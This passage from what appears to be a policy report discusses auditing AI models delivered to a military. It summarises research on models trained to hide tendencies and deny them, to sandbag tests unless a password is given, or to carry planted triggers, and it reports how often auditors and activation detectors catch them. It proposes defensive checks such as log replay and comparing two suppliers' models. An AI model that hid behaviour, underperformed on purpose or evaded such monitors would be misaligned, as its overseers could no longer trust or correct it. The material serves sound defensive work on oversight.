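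Hidden behaviour doesn't always need a trigger phrase. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden tendency. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

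Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the tendency into the model. With the best tool, the investigator was right more than 80% of the time on models trained with one method, but the tool helped much less with another. A military evaluator would not know which method a saboteur had used. The evaluator would also face a harder task than the investigator did, because every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden tendency, while a delivered model might have none.

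The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind test in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

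Five models and one team are a very small sample, and the people who built the models were trying to fool the testers. The exercise did produce a useful technique: when a model had been made to underperform, training it on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. This sometimes improved ordinary models too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was underperforming deliberately. Staff in an enclave that holds the weights could try it on a copy.

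The strongest detection results come from watching a model's internal calculations as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments in which simple detectors scored above 0.99 at recognising that a sabotaged model was about to misbehave, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Reese and colleagues report averages of 0.998 for one way of planting a trigger and 0.865 for another. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated prompts with known triggers from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the internal signals that revealed a trigger did not always control the behaviour.

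A detector of this kind is useful only if it runs beside the model in the enclave and somebody responds to what it finds, so it is a form of oversight after delivery. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as well as tests before deployment, even though their programme originally aimed to inspect finished models.

### Checks that work without a connection

The military can do much of this oversight itself without a live link to the developer. Four methods are practical, and they catch different faults.

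| Method | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the enclave's own logs | A new version that does worse on real work | Problems with tasks that have never come up |
| Compare two suppliers' models | Wrong answers and triggers that affect only one of them | Mistakes both models make |
| Bring in independent cleared evaluators | Faults that users have accepted or not noticed | Carefully hidden behaviour |
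| Require signed training records | Unapproved changes, and other models with the same flawed data | Harmful data nobody recognised, or a false record |

Replaying logged prompts adapts OpenAI's method to classified work. If the server handles 5,000 prompts in an eight-hour day, it could replay about 10,000 overnight, and 100,000 in ten nights. If none of those 100,000 replays failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.003%, or about one failure a week. People could not read that many answers, so another model would have to judge most of them, and the limit would apply only to failures which that model detected.

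To test a new model realistically by replaying past prompts, the enclave has to save each prompt with the documents the original model received, because the same search may return different documents today. At 150 kilobytes per record, 100,000 records take up only 15 GB. The new model should run in isolation during the replay, with copies of its tools that cannot send or delete anything. This test is impossible on systems that erase conversations after each session.

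Old logs cannot show how well a model will perform on a new mission. When an integrator adds a tool or a new group of analysts starts using the model, people should check its early answers as if it were newly installed. Six hundred answers without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate for the new work down to 0.5%. That is far from certainty, but it might be enough to decide whether analysts can rely on the model for a first draft.

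Independent evaluators can examine things that users would not think to try. The cloud hosts that now do some of the testing have a commercial interest in approval, and the units that want the model are in a hurry, so it makes sense for some evaluators to answer to neither. Reese and colleagues recommend a certification body or a dedicated red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The British exercise suggests that such a team needs more than 240 person-hours and permission to train copies of the model. The team does not always need to see the model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from their judge, the average error of their forecasts rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

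A signed training record would list the hashes of the data and software used at each stage and who approved them. The developer could deliver it on the same disk as the weights. It would not show that the data was harmless, and a dishonest developer could sign a false record. It would be most useful after somebody found a fault, because investigators could trace the data responsible and identify every other model trained on it.

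Comparing two suppliers' models is the best of these checks against a planted trigger, because a phrase that sets off one company's model will probably not affect the other's. It works well for questions with a definite answer, such as which port a ship visited. If each model is wrong on 1% of 5,000 such questions a day, and a tenth of those errors are identical, the models will disagree on about 90 questions a day, which a few people could check. The comparison will miss the roughly five questions on which both models give the same wrong answer.

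Written summaries are harder to compare because two good ones rarely match. Sheahan and Carroll had one model judge 15 models from four companies on the same 10,000 prompts. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. A military could use a judge from a supplier with no models in the comparison. It should also be cautious about small differences. If two models fail three and six of the same 3,000 tests, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the models were equally good.

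The Department of War already has several suppliers, so the main obstacle to running a second model is hardware. A server with room for only one model at a time could load the second each night and rerun the day's questions, but the analysts would not learn about a wrong answer until the next morning.
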